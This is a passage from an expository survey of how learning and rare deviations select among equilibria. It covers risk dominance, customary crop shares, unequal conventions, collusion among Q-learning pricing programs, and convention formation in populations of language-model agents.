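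Like Skyrms, they treat the choice as a stag hunt between grim trigger and always-defect, and they derive a measure of risk from it. It is the probability that the partner plays grim trigger at which the two strategies are equally good. In the game from the opening section, where the possible payoffs are 4, 3, 1 and 0, a player who chooses grim trigger over always-defect gains (3δ − 1)/(1 − δ) if the partner also plays grim trigger and loses 1 if the partner defects. The strategies are equally good when the partner plays grim trigger with probability

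(1 − δ) / (2δ).

At δ = 0.4, cooperation is an equilibrium, but it is worth trying only if a player is at least 75 per cent sure that the partner will cooperate. The threshold falls to 50 per cent at δ = 0.5, above which cooperation is risk dominant, and to about 6 per cent at δ = 0.9.

Dal Bó and Fréchette found that cooperation is more common when it can be an equilibrium, but that this is far from enough to make most people cooperate. Cooperation rates are high only when the threshold is low. Risk dominance is therefore a useful guide in these games, particularly if we treat it as a matter of degree.

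Risk dominance leaves much unexplained. Where cooperation is only slightly risk dominant, some groups learn to cooperate and others learn to defect. The measure also considers only two strategies, but people use more than two. Always-defect, grim trigger and tit-for-tat account for most of what they do. Win-stay lose-shift, which did very well in simulated evolution, is rare.

### Which division becomes customary

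Outside the laboratory, people often divide a surplus according to custom. Suppose landlords and tenants must agree how to share a crop worth 100, and the law reserves at least 20 for the landlord. If the two sides propose different divisions, neither gets anything. Any lawful division that gives both sides something can then be a convention.

Young proved which of these conventions is selected when mistakes are rare and equally likely. Under the custom of equal shares, landlords would be most tempted by a contract that gives them nearly everything. If a fraction p of tenants offers this by mistake, a landlord gets 50(1 − p) on average by keeping to the custom and about 100p by accepting the new terms, so p has to reach a third before landlords switch. The best lawful contract for tenants gives them 80, and landlords would have to offer it 38 per cent of the time before tenants switched.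 It therefore takes fewer mistakes to make landlords abandon equal shares than to make tenants do so.

If tenants get 44 and landlords 56, neither group gains by switching to another contract until about 36 per cent of the other group deviates by mistake. Each side then receives the same fraction, five ninths, of the most it could get under any contract. As the possible contracts become more finely spaced, the selected convention approaches this division, which economists call the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution.

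The result depends on what happens when proposals don't match exactly. In an earlier model of Young's, people still get what they ask for if the two demands add up to less than the whole crop. Rare mistakes then select the Nash bargaining solution, the division that maximises the product of the two gains, which is 50–50 here. The biased logit rule of Hwang, Lim and colleagues selects a third solution, which gives both sides equal gains and is also 50–50 in this example. Young expects many models of this type to favour a division near the middle.

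### When the disadvantaged deviate on purpose

In Young's theorem, landlords abandon equal shares because too many tenants mistakenly offer them nearly the whole crop. Naidu, Hwang and Bowles (2009), in *Evolutionary Bargaining with Intentional Idiosyncratic Play*, proposed that people deviate only towards arrangements that would benefit them if enough others did the same. Hwang, Naidu and Bowles (2017), in *Social Conflict and the Evolution of Unequal Conventions*, showed that such deviations can make an unequal and wasteful custom stochastically stable.

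Suppose there are 100 landlords and 200 tenants. An unequal contract pays a landlord 4 and a tenant 1, and an equal contract pays 3 each. If they propose different contracts, both get nothing. The following numbers of people have to deviate at once before the other side wants to switch:

| Who deviates | To leave the unequal contract | To leave the equal contract |
|---|---|---|
| Landlords | 25 | 75 |
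| Tenants | 115 | 86 |

If everyone is equally likely to make mistakes, it takes 25 mistakes to move the population away from the unequal contract and 75 to move it away from the equal one, so the equal contract is selected. Both changes depend on landlords, who in the first case give up their own advantage by mistake.

If people deviate only in their own interest, only tenants can end the unequal contract, which takes 115 of them, and only landlords can end the equal one, which takes 75. The unequal contract now wins because it takes more deviations to end, even though it yields a total of 5 per pair instead of 6 and the equal contract is risk dominant. With only 100 tenants, 58 could end the unequal contract, and the equal one would win again. The result changes at about 131 tenants.

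So the tenants are at a disadvantage because there are so many of them. Each person deviates independently, and four sevenths of a large group are less likely to deviate at the same time by chance than four sevenths of a small one. This differs from the familiar argument that members of large groups leave the effort to others.

Deviations needn't be purely self-interested for this to happen. Suppose people deviate in their own interest with probability ε and against it with probability ε to the power ι. The 25 landlords needed to end the unequal contract then count as 25ι ordinary mistakes, so the unequal contract is selected if ι is above 3. In Lim and Neary's first game, when a was the best reply, the group that disliked it deviated 20.9 per cent of the time and the other group 2.3 per cent, which corresponds to an ι of about 2.4. Their other comparisons give values between 1.3 and 2.6,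 apart from the outlier in the second game. This is a strong bias, but too weak to reverse the outcome in the example. People may instead deviate against their interest a fixed fraction as often as they deviate in their interest, in which case the bias would make no difference in the limit. Data from a single level of noise can't distinguish these two possibilities.

Hwang and colleagues extend the argument to networks, where the unequal custom can survive if poor people deal with only a few of the rich, while the rich deal with many of the poor. If a few landlords demand better terms for themselves, a whole village can come to accept them, which encourages neighbouring landlords to demand the same. Information can have a similar effect, because a handful of deviations influences people who see only a few members of the other group more than people who see many. Hwang and colleagues suggest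 that this may help explain why unequal customs between men and women persist in places where men move about in public and women mostly stay at home.

They illustrate the theory with three historical changes in which, on their reading, custom gave way before the law did:

- **English serfdom** disappeared between about 1350 and 1450, although Parliament never formally abolished it. On one manor, historians count 21 individual refusals to perform labour services between 1288 and 1339, and 191 between 1353 and 1403.
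- **Apartheid in South African workplaces** began to weaken after the Durban strikes of 1973 and the Soweto uprising of 1976. The share of black production workers in manufacturing rose sharply between 1974 and 1980, a decade before the constitutional negotiations.
- **Segregation in the southern United States** also broke down in many places before the Civil Rights Act of 1964. Within a year of the first sit-in in 1960, white citizens in more than 100 cities had desegregated lunch counters.

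In each case, the people who deviated were those who stood to gain, which fits this theory much better than mistakes by the privileged. The cases fit some of its other assumptions less well. The model assumes that people deviate independently, but churches, unions and the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, helped to organise the American protests. In England, the Black Death of 1349 killed up to half the population in some areas and made labour scarce, which would have improved the tenants' terms under many theories. Hwang and colleagues reply that scarcity alone doesn't explain why so many different customs vanished together, or why this happened a generation after the plague. They also argue that tenants could force a change more easily once there were fewer of them. But in the model this depends on the number of tenants per landlord, so the plague would have helped only if it killed a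 larger share of tenants than of landlords.

### What a patchwork of customs can show

If conventions spread through local contact, neighbours should follow the same custom, and there should be sharp boundaries between regions with different customs. Desegregation in the American South looked like this for a time. In some towns the motels had desegregated but the hotels had not, and in others the reverse was true.

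Young and Mary Burke looked for such a pattern in farm contracts. Their 2001 study of Illinois, *Competition and Custom in Economic Contracts*, found that nearly all crop-sharing contracts gave the tenant half, three fifths or two thirds of the crop. Most contracts in the north of the state used equal shares, while tenants in the south usually got more. Terms were almost uniform within a region and changed abruptly at its boundaries. Soil quality varies a good deal from farm to farm, so we would expect shares to vary too if landlords and tenants bargained over each farm separately. Young and Burke concluded that custom keeps the shares uniform within each region.

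However, a map of contracts can't establish how the customs arose. The north has better soil on average, so the difference between the regions may partly reflect the land. Neighbouring farmers may also use the same lawyers, banks and advisers, or face the same costs for labour and machinery. Any of these could produce a patchwork of contracts even if no farmer paid attention to what the others did. Al-Ubaydli raised the same difficulty about laboratory groups. A lasting pattern can come from history or from a lasting cause that nobody has measured.

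The uniform terms within each region are better evidence for custom than the differences between regions, because the terms stay the same even where a known cause varies. But this uniformity doesn't show whether rare mistakes selected these particular shares. We can observe only one history of Illinois, and a survey from a single year can't show how often farmers depart from the local custom, in which direction, or how long a custom lasts. To measure these, researchers would need records of contracts over many decades, including the unusual ones that nobody copied.

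## Reinforcement learners in repeated games

When computer programs learn by trial and error, the programmer writes the rule for how and how often they deviate, so we can work out what difference that rule makes. Nobody controls how or how often the players deviate in experiments with people.

Q-learning is one of the simplest methods of this kind. The program keeps a number Q(s, a) for each action a in each situation s. The number estimates the total discounted payoff from taking that action now and choosing well afterwards. After each round, the program updates the number for the action it has just taken:

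new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × [payoff + δ × highest Q in the next situation].

The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the number moves towards the new estimate in the square brackets, and δ is the discount factor.

A program that always took the action with the highest Q-value might never discover that another action is better. Under ε-greedy exploration, the program takes the highest-valued action with probability 1 − ε and otherwise picks an action at random. These random picks correspond to the mistakes in the selection theorems because they can move a pair of programs from one resting point to another, so the tree method applies as ε goes to zero. The state of the process is now the full list of both programs' Q-values. These values can preserve the effect of an exploration for long periods, so several explorations can add up even if they happen far apart in time.

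Economists study Q-learners mainly because firms let software set their prices. In 2020, Emilio Calvano and three colleagues published influential simulations of such software in *Artificial intelligence, algorithmic pricing, and collusion*. Their programs could condition on past prices, and they learned to keep prices above the competitive level and to punish price cuts. The programs explored less and less during each simulation, so each pair's strategies eventually stopped changing. Critics have argued that the apparent collusion may be a by-product of this decline in exploration, in which case it would not last if the programs kept exploring.

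### Programs without memory

In *Memoryless Algorithmic Collusion*, Xu and Zhao (2024) tested this for the simplest programs, which have no memory of past rounds and keep one Q-value per action. Their results cover the prisoner's dilemma, price competition between two firms and several kinds of auction. Each of these games has only one strict equilibrium, but the learning process has many resting points. If both programs keep taking the same action, its Q-value settles at the payoff divided by 1 − δ. Without exploration, neither program switches actions as long as its other Q-values are lower, so any common price can last forever.

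Take the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 4, 3, 1 and 0, and let δ and α both be 1/2. Suppose both programs cooperate, with a Q-value of 6 for cooperation and 2 for defection. The following can then happen:

1. One program tries defection and earns 4. The new estimate is 4 + 6/2 = 7, so its Q-value for defection rises from 2 to 4.5. This is still below 6, so the program goes back to cooperating.
2. Perhaps a million rounds later, it tries defection again, and the Q-value rises to 5.75.
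3. A third try raises it to about 6.4, and the program now defects regularly.
4. Its partner earns nothing by cooperating and soon defects too. After some back and forth, both settle on defection.

Further exploration brings the Q-values to 2 for defection and 1 for cooperation. If one program now tries cooperation, it earns 0, and its Q-value for cooperation stays at 0 + 2/2 = 1. Cooperation can return only if both programs try it in the same round, when each earns 3 and the Q-value for cooperation rises to 2.5. The programs therefore stop cooperating after a wait of order 1/ε and stop defecting after a wait of order 1/ε². As with Ellison's mouse that becomes a bat, change is faster when the steps can happen one at a time. As exploration becomes rarer, the share of time the programs spend cooperating goes to zero.

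Xu and Zhao proved the same result for all the games they consider. From any collusive resting point, a series of single explorations can lead to the equilibrium, but leaving the equilibrium takes at least two explorations at once. The equilibrium is therefore the only stochastically stable outcome.

### Why collusion can last so long

The proof is harder when there are many prices, because exploration can make bad actions look good. Suppose a program earns 5 per round at a collusive price and δ is 0.9, so the Q-value of that price is 50. If the program tries a low price that earns 1, its new estimate of the low price's Q-value is 1 + 0.9 × 50 = 46. Charging the low price forever would be worth only 10, but the estimate includes the value of returning to the collusive price in the next round.

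When two programs undercut each other, they eventually reach prices with inflated Q-values like this one. They charge such a price until its Q-value falls, then both jump back to higher prices. This cycle can repeat, but a program abandons a price only after that price's Q-value has fallen. If only one program explores, each cycle makes the other program's Q-values less inflated, until the equilibrium price is the best one left. If both explore at random, they keep trying unprofitable prices and inflating the Q-values again.

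Xu and Zhao simulated two firms whose pricing programs had 100 prices to choose from and an exploration rate of one in ten billion. They describe the process as a random walk towards the equilibrium. If exploration moves the programs closer to the equilibrium on average, the expected time to reach it grows roughly in proportion to the distance. If exploration moves them further away on average, the time grows exponentially with the distance. A higher discount factor increases the distance and makes exploration less helpful, so it slows convergence enormously. A lower learning rate can either slow convergence or speed it up. The programs converged in a manageable time when Xu and Zhao barred just one of them from trying unprofitable prices.

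Collusion between these programs is therefore temporary in theory, but it can last longer than any practical simulation. It also depends on each program updating its estimate only for the action it took. If the programs also calculate what every other action would have earned against the opponent's move, they reach the equilibrium even without exploration.

### Exploration that depends on Q-values

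Xu and Zhao's theorem requires all explorations to be about equally rare, and Arthur Dolgopolov's *Reinforcement learning in a prisoner's dilemma* (2024) shows why this matters. Dolgopolov studied programs that ignore the future (δ = 0), including some that use Boltzmann exploration, the logit rule applied to Q-values. Xu and Zhao report that mutual cooperation can be stochastically stable with Boltzmann exploration under some conditions.

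For example, suppose the payoff from mutual cooperation is 3.5 instead of 3, and the learning rate is 1/2. Two cooperating programs can each have a Q-value of 3.5 for cooperation and 1 for defection. Under Boltzmann exploration, the transition cost of trying defection is the difference, 2.5. When both defect, their Q-values can be 1 for defection and 0 for cooperation. Both must try cooperation at once to escape, so the transition cost is 1 + 1 = 2. Cooperation is selected because leaving it has the higher transition cost. Under ε-greedy exploration, every exploration has the same transition cost, so defection is selected because leaving it takes two explorations instead of one.

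The order in which limits are taken also matters. Banchio and Mantegazza (2022) let the learning rate go to zero while programs kept exploring, and found that two programs could cycle between cooperation and defection indefinitely. Their approximation replaces random updates with average ones, so if two programs start with the same Q-values, their Q-values stay equal. Real programs explore at different moments, so their Q-values diverge, which can lead to lasting defection. In simulations by Xu and Zhao, reducing the exploration rate from 10 per cent to 0.001 per cent made cooperation less common when the rewards for cooperating were moderate, whereas the approximation predicted that cooperation would become more common.

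### Programs that remember one round

A program that remembers the last round of a prisoner's dilemma can be in four situations, so it keeps eight Q-values. Its strategy is the action with the higher Q-value in each situation. With one round of memory, the game can have the three equilibria that Usui and Ueda found: always-defect, grim trigger and win-stay lose-shift.

Meylahn and Schäfer (2026), in *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners*, kept the exploration and learning rates constant, because a firm in a changing market would probably need its software to keep exploring. The programs therefore never stop moving among pairs of strategies, and we can only ask what share of the time they spend at each. If the learning rate is low enough, every pair in which each strategy is a best reply to some opposing strategy keeps recurring. Meylahn and Schäfer conjecture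 that these shares also converge to the same values from every starting point.

They predict these shares by comparing how easily chance can upset each equilibrium. A program changes strategy when its two Q-values in some situation swap order. This is most likely in the situation where the two values are closest. If exploration is rare, the gap between the values equals what a player loses by deviating once and then returning to the strategy.

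With payoffs 4, 3, 1 and 0, a player who deviates once against always-defect loses 1. The same player against win-stay lose-shift gains 1 immediately but loses 2 in the next round, for a net loss of 2δ − 1 after discounting. This loss is smaller than 1 for any δ below 1, so by this measure win-stay lose-shift is always easier to destabilize than always-defect.

If mutual cooperation pays 3.5 instead, a cheater gains only 0.5 and then loses 2.5. The net loss is 2.5δ − 0.5, which is greater than 1 if δ is above 0.6. Win-stay lose-shift should then outlast defection. In general, let T be the payoff to a lone defector, R the payoff to mutual cooperation, P the payoff to mutual defection and S the payoff to a lone cooperator. With exploration rate ε, the threshold is

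δ* = 2(T + P − R − S) / {(1 − ε)[2(R − P) − ε(R + T − P − S)]}.

More exploration raises the threshold because random moves weaken the link between what a player does and what happens next. In the game with 3.5 for mutual cooperation, the discount factor δ must be above 0.77 if the programs explore 10 per cent of the time, and no value of δ is high enough if they explore 20 per cent of the time.

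Grim trigger hardly appeared in the simulations. Two players who use it rarely recover from a slip, although it might seem the more stable way to cooperate because a cheater loses much more against it.

Meylahn and Schäfer tested the formula on 13,680 combinations of payoffs and learning settings, running each from ten starting points for 200 million rounds. They used the macro F1 score to measure how well the formula predicted whether the learners would play cooperative strategies most of the time. This score penalises both false predictions and missed cases, and averages the result over the two possible outcomes. A perfect rule scores 1, while a rule that always makes the same prediction scores at most 0.5. The formula scored between 0.85 and 0.95, which is impressive given that it uses only the gaps between Q-values and ignores how much those values fluctuate.

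The formula predicts mutual defection better than mutual cooperation. It scored about 0.95 on whether both programs would defect in most rounds, but only 0.6 to 0.7 on whether both would cooperate in at least half of them. Near the threshold and above it, one program defected while the other cooperated in many rounds.

The starting point also mattered for much longer when learning and exploration rates were low. With both at 2.5 per cent, runs from different starts did not reliably come to agree within 200 million rounds, and the formula's score fell to 0.82.

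### Programs that explore less when they do well

Wang and Wu (2026), in *How Learning Selects Equilibria and When It Leads to Collusion*, designed a learning rule that selects among such equilibria according to what the players earn. It extends the rule in *Learning with Episodic Hypothesis Testing in General Games* to repeated play. Each program has a belief about the other players' strategies, meaning a probability for each of their actions after every history it can remember. Learning proceeds in long blocks of rounds called epochs:

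1. During an epoch, each program plays a nearly best reply to its belief, with a little randomness.
2. At the end, it may test whether the belief fits what it has observed.
3. If the belief fails the test, the program draws a new one at random.
4. If the belief passes, the program usually keeps it, but still draws a new one with probability ξ^f(V).

Here ξ is a small number, V is the program's expected discounted payoff under its belief, and f is an increasing function chosen by the designer. A program with a higher V therefore explores less. If ξ is 0.1 and f(V) = V, a program with V = 3 explores after one passed test in 1,000, and a program with V = 9 explores after one in a billion.

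When every belief is close enough to the truth to pass a correct test, the programs are playing an approximate equilibrium. They can leave it only if at least one program explores. This is easiest for the program with the lowest f(V), and the transition cost is that f(V). Wang and Wu assume that a program can always find a new belief that changes its behaviour enough to make every program's belief wrong. All the programs may then draw new beliefs, which can happen to form any other equilibrium. These later steps require no further exploration, so the transition cost of leaving an equilibrium is the same whichever equilibrium the programs reach next.

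This makes the tree calculation easy. A tree pointing to an equilibrium contains one exit from each of the others, so its total cost is the sum of every exit cost except that equilibrium's own. The tree with the lowest total cost therefore points to the equilibrium with the highest exit cost. The stochastically stable outcomes are the ones that maximise the lowest f(V) among the players.

Suppose two programs play the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 4, 3, 1 and 0, with δ at 2/3. If they remember at least three rounds, they can also sustain an unfair cycle in which the first program exploits the second in every third round. Ignoring the small randomness in their play, the values are:

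| Equilibrium | Value to the first program | Value to the second program | Exit cost if f(V) = V for both | Exit cost if f(V) = V/2 for the first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual defection | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Mutual cooperation | 9 | 9 | 9 | 4.5 |
| Unfair cycle | 9.6 | 7.1 | 7.1 | 4.8 |

If both programs use f(V) = V, learning selects mutual cooperation from these three. If the designer halves f for the first program, that program explores more readily at any given payoff. Learning then selects the unfair cycle that favours the first program, so a program can gain from exploring more readily.

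The result depends heavily on this exploration rule. If programs explored at the same rate whatever they earned, every equilibrium would have the same exit cost, and all of them would be stochastically stable. If programs explored more when they did well, the selection would reverse. With f(V) = 10 − V, for example, the exit cost would be 7 for mutual defection and 1 for mutual cooperation. The choice of rule can determine the outcome, as Bergin and Lipman showed for mistakes in general. Wang and Wu's rule resembles Bergin and Lipman's suggestion that people experiment less when they are already doing well, but here the designer builds in that tendency.

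### Memory and collusion between firms

Longer memory can't lower the selected minimum value if the learning settings stay the same. A program that remembers four rounds can behave exactly like one that remembers three by ignoring the oldest round. So every equilibrium available with the shorter memory remains available, and the longer memory may add better ones.

Wang and Wu applied this to Cournot competition, in which firms choose how much to produce and the price falls as total output rises. Suppose two firms have no costs, produce whole units, and sell at a price of 12 minus their total output. In the competitive equilibrium, each produces 4 units and earns 16. If each produced 3, each would earn 18, the highest average profit possible. But either firm could then raise its output to 4 and earn 20 for one round.

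The firms can remove this temptation if they remember past rounds. Each starts by producing 3 units, and if observed outputs reveal a deviation, both produce 4 for the next two rounds. A firm that deviates gains 2 at once but loses 2 in each punishment round, so a sufficiently patient firm won't deviate. Wang and Wu's proof uses such a punishment and allows for some noise in what the firms observe. Because both firms earn nearly 18 in one equilibrium, the selected equilibrium must also give the worse-off firm nearly 18.

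They proved that every stochastically stable outcome is collusive, in the sense that even the lowest profit exceeds the lowest profit in the competitive equilibrium. If the firms have the same costs, profits can come arbitrarily close to the best that equal outputs allow. Producing the competitive quantities forever is still an equilibrium, but learning does not select it. The theorem requires several conditions:

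- some combination of outputs gives every firm more than the competitive equilibrium does;
- the firms are patient, have long enough memories, and observe output accurately enough;
- they all use the same increasing function f, and the designer has tuned the other learning settings to the game.

Unlike ordinary pricing software, these programs need a model of the market, must begin and end their epochs together, and must restart the game repeatedly to collect data. The number of possible beliefs grows very quickly with memory length. Suppose a program in the prisoner's dilemma estimates its opponent's probabilities to the nearest tenth. It has about 161,000 possible beliefs if it remembers one round, and about 7 × 10²¹ if it remembers two. Since it draws new beliefs at random, it could take an extremely long time to find the selected equilibrium.

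This theorem is consistent with Xu and Zhao's result that collusion eventually fails, because their programs have no memory and can't make tomorrow's price depend on what a rival does today. Memory makes collusive equilibria possible but doesn't guarantee that learning will select them. Among Meylahn and Schäfer's programs, which remember one round and explore at a constant rate, defection still dominates for many payoffs. Wang and Wu's programs collude because their exploration rule also makes profitable equilibria harder to leave.

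### Anticipating how the other player learns

Enlarging an equilibrium's basin of attraction is another way to make learning more likely to reach it. Policy-gradient learners directly adjust the probabilities of their actions, in small steps that raise their expected payoff. They converge to a stable equilibrium if they start near it, so the starting point largely determines which equilibrium they reach.

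In the stag hunt with payoffs 4, 3 and 0, suppose you hunt stag with probability p and the other hunter does so with probability q. Your expected payoff is 4pq + 3(1 − p), which changes with p at the rate 4q − 3. An ordinary learner therefore becomes more likely to hunt stag only if q is above 75 per cent.

But the other hunter is learning too, and next changes q by α(4p − 3), where α sets the size of the step. If you raise p by a small amount, that step increases by 4α times the amount. Each unit of q adds 4p to your payoff, so taking this effect into account adds 16αp to the rate at which you change p, which always favours stag. With α at 0.05, two hunters who both do this and start with the same probability of hunting stag now move towards stag if that probability is above 62.5 per cent.

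In *Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via Opponent-Aware Basin Entry*, Shcherbinin, Redina and colleagues (2026) tested a more elaborate method that accounts for several future updates. They started pairs of learners in a stag hunt from each point on a 21 × 21 grid of probabilities. Ordinary learners reached the cooperative equilibrium from 27.0 per cent of the grid, while learners using this method reached it from 42.6 per cent.

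The method corrects for both the learner's own future updates and the other player's. In a separate test with 100 starting points, correcting only for the learner's own updates made no difference, while correcting only for the other player's produced the whole improvement, from 27 to 42 per cent. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, correcting only for the other player's updates raised the share of successful runs from 8 to 32 per cent, and using both corrections raised it to 37 per cent.

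Anticipation can also move the resting point slightly away from the equilibrium of the original game. Shcherbinin and colleagues therefore propose switching anticipation off once the learners are in the right basin. This preserved the improvement in the stag hunt, where 42.5 per cent of runs ended in cooperation, compared with 41.25 per cent when anticipation stayed on.

The results were much weaker with neural networks. In Overcooked, a game in which two cooks must cooperate to deliver soup, the median score was zero for every method. Learners that used only the correction for the other player's updates had the highest average because one of their 25 runs scored 117.

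Even in the stag hunt, more than half of the starting points still led to the hare equilibrium. Anticipation improves the chances of reaching the better equilibrium, but runs from different starting points can end differently.

### One equilibrium without a fixed ranking of options

Even if learning selects a single equilibrium, the players may not behave as if they had a fixed ranking of their current options. In the two-firm example, no equilibrium of the single-round game gives both firms more than 16. If both learn to earn nearly 18, their output must depend on what happened in earlier rounds.

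Two programs that play win-stay lose-shift show what this looks like from outside:

| Last round | Next round |
|---|---|
| Both cooperated | Both cooperate |
| One cooperated and one defected | Both defect |
| Both defected | Both cooperate |

Suppose we treat the pair as one agent that chooses among the same four combinations of actions, with the same payoffs, in every round. After one program slips, the pair chooses mutual defection, even though mutual cooperation would give both programs more. In the next round, it chooses mutual cooperation. No fixed ranking of the four combinations fits both choices.

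Each program has a consistent objective, which is to maximise its own discounted payoff given how the other responds. We can explain its choices if we know the last round and the other program's strategy, but not from the current options alone.

Wang and Wu's process does have a fixed ranking of whole patterns of response, since it favours whichever equilibrium has the highest minimum f(V). But no program in the system calculates this ranking, and it may not determine every detail of the pattern. For instance, grim trigger and win-stay lose-shift both give each program 9 in the example above as long as no program makes a mistake.

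## Populations of language models that form conventions

Unlike the Q-learners of the previous section, a large language model can adapt to earlier rounds while its weights, the numbers set during training, stay the same. It assigns a probability to each possible next word of a text, and if the text includes a record of earlier rounds, the probabilities depend on that record. Several researchers have used this ability to test whether populations of language models settle on a convention, and whether it is the same one each time.

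### Twenty-four agents and ten names

In the naming game, two agents drawn at random from a population each choose a name, and they succeed if they choose the same one. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, ran it with 24 agents and ten single-letter names. They tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and three versions of Meta's Llama, and all the agents in a population ran on the same model. The prompt, which Anagnou and Salge (2026) quote in *In Search of Machine Normativity*, sets the payoff at 100 points for a match and minus 50 for a mismatch. It lists the agent's last five interactions and describes a game between two players, without mentioning a population.

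Since every name gives the same reward, the game has ten equally good and equally safe conventions. Populations of all four models each settled on a single name. Three of the models took at most 15 rounds, and Llama 2, the oldest, took longer. Populations of 200 also agreed, after about the same number of interactions per agent.

Some names won far more often than others. When the agents could choose from the whole alphabet, they always settled on A, because nearly every agent chose A in its first interaction. But some names also had an advantage when single agents showed no preference. In one test with only the letters M and Q, it arose in three steps:

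1. In the first interaction, agents showed no significant preference for either letter.
2. In the second, an agent whose first choice had matched repeated it 99.4 per cent of the time, and one whose choice had not matched switched 97.3 per cent of the time. This gave neither letter an advantage.
3. In the third, an agent that had chosen M and then Q, and failed both times, chose M 84.8 per cent of the time. An agent with the mirror-image history, Q and then M, chose Q only 45.1 per cent of the time.

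If the letters were interchangeable, the last two percentages would be equal. Because they favour M, agents meet M more often in later interactions, and M usually becomes the convention. Flint Ashery and colleagues call this a collective bias, which testing a single agent with an empty history would not reveal.

### Tipping points in models and people

Once a population had agreed on a name, Flint Ashery and colleagues added a committed minority of agents that always used a different one. If the minority exceeded a critical size, everyone else adopted its name; otherwise, the population stayed in a mixed state. Names that tended to win when a population started without a convention also took a larger minority to overturn. Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) report in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* that the critical share ranged from 2 to 67 per cent,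 depending on the model.

In a well-known experiment with people, the critical share needed to overturn a convention was between 21 and 25 per cent. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, Bin Tareaf (2026) looked for the same threshold in twelve small open models. Ten of them formed conventions, while Qwen1.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B never did under the standard prompt. Of the seven models with a measurable threshold, two tipped at 20 per cent and five needed 30 per cent or more, so none fell within the human range. In two others, even a minority of 40 per cent failed to overturn the convention. One agent is about 4 per cent of a population of 24, so the two models that tipped at 20 per cent hardly differ from people, but the others do.

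Small changes to the prompt mattered as much as the choice of model. Phi-3 formed a convention in 90 per cent of runs when the prompt described the agent's persona in a sentence, and in no runs when the prompt put the same description in a table. Llama-3.1-8B went from never forming a convention to always forming one when Bin Tareaf gave the agents a self-interested persona.

### Are the models repeating what they have read?

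Christopher Barrie and Petter Törnberg objected in 2025 that the models' training data include work on coordination games, so the models may recognise the game and reproduce its known outcome. When they showed a model the prompt and asked about it, the model identified a coordination game, recommended repeating a choice after a success, and predicted rapid convergence. Barrie and Törnberg also considered convergence trivial if agents keep using a name that has worked.

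Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, point out that the advice to stick to the first successful name suits a game with one partner. In a population, it would hinder agreement because different pairs start with different names. When the researchers asked several models whether the game was against one player or a population, the models always answered one player.

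Suppose there are two names, M and Q, and every agent repeats its choice after a match and switches after a mismatch. When an agent using M meets one using Q, they swap names, so the number of agents using each name never changes and the population never agrees. A remembered rule of thumb is therefore not enough to produce a convention. The agents must also respond to longer stretches of their history.

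The reply also argues that a model can't predict which name will win just from knowing the game, since the rewards favour none of them and the collective bias differs between models. Committed minorities also overturn established conventions, and some populations of Llama 3.1 abandon a weak name for a stronger one without any committed agents. Models following a script that ends in agreement should instead keep the convention they reached.

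These arguments leave open the possibility that training plays a part. In Bin Tareaf's experiment, six models agreed by 50 interactions, the earliest point at which his test could detect agreement. In the five whose full records he kept, the first twenty interactions all matched, always on the first name in a list that every agent saw in the same order. When he shuffled the list separately for each agent, those five models needed 75 to 129 interactions to agree, but they still settled on the same name as before. So the agents shared a preference for a particular name, and the shared order had let them agree without the little negotiation they otherwise needed. Even with shuffled lists, they agreed much faster than agents in the classical naming game, who have no such preference and take about 2,100 interactions.

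Flint Ashery and colleagues shuffled their lists from the start, so the order of names can't explain their results. A shared preference can explain why their agents chose A from the full alphabet, but not why groups favored one name over another when single agents chose both equally often. Bin Tareaf also found that whether a model could name an experiment when asked did not predict how it behaved.

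### When the same word always wins

With 24 agents, repeated runs can end in different conventions. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, asked what happens as the population grows. Running thousands of language models would cost too much, so they replaced the models with tables of probabilities:

1. They limited the game to two words, such as "he" and "she", and kept the memory of five interactions. An agent can then have 1,365 different histories, including the empty one.
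2. They put each history into the prompt and read off the probability that the model would choose each word.
3. They simulated agents that look up their history in this table, choose a word at random with the listed probabilities, and add the result to their history.
4. They ran each simulation until 98 per cent of recent interactions were matches, or for at most 1,000 rounds, where a round has as many interactions as there are agents.

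They did this for eleven pairs of words and four models: GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B, Phi-4 and QwQ-32B, from the Qwen family. All four are well behind the best current models. In tests, the simulated agents behaved much like the real models.

Interaction can strengthen the agents' preferences, create a preference where single agents are neutral, or reverse one. For example, single Llama agents prefer "straight" to "gay", but populations of six or more tend to settle on "gay". Which word wins also depends on the model. When the choice is between "her" and "his", QwQ and Phi-4 populations settle on "her", while GPT-4o and Llama populations settle on "his", although single agents of all four models have nearly the same preferences.

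As populations grew, one word won more and more often. GPT-4o populations choosing between "White" and "African" settled on "African" in 63 per cent of runs at the smallest size shown, then in 72, 98 and finally 100 per cent as the size increased. Above some threshold, every run that reached agreement ended with the same word. The threshold depends on both the model and the pair of words:

- For Llama with "short" and "tall", two agents are enough.
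- For GPT-4o with "he" and "she", it lies between 1,000 and 5,000 agents, since Passaro and colleagues found that "she" won 95 per cent of runs at the first size and all of them at the second.
- For QwQ with "Black" and "White", it is around 10,000.

Luck matters in a small population because a few early choices can fill most agents' memories. In a very large one, it averages out. The share x_k of agents with history k then changes at the rate

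−x_k + Σᵢ Σⱼ xᵢ xⱼ P_k(i, j),

where P_k(i, j) is the probability that an agent with history i moves to history k after meeting an agent with history j. The first term counts agents that leave history k, and the sum counts those that arrive at it. The equation contains no randomness, and every simulation starts with empty histories, so a large population always follows the same path.

The losing word can still be a stable convention. Flint and colleagues tested whether a population that already agrees on a word returns to it after a very small disturbance. With GPT-4o and Phi-4, populations return to either word in all eleven pairs. With QwQ they do so in eight pairs, and with Llama in only two. When both words are stable, each has its own basin of attraction, and a population with no history starts in the winning word's basin. It therefore never reaches the losing word, even though a population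 that already agreed on that word would keep it.

This fits Sandholm's point that a large population's initial state decides which convention we see. Here the initial state is always the same, so the outcome is predictable. Anagnou and Salge call a regularity a norm only if similar communities can end up with different regularities. By that definition, the same game can produce a norm in a small population but not in a large one.

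Some populations never agree. Large Llama populations remain in a mixed state when they choose between "old" and "young" or between "less" and "more".

### When the winner is a matter of luck

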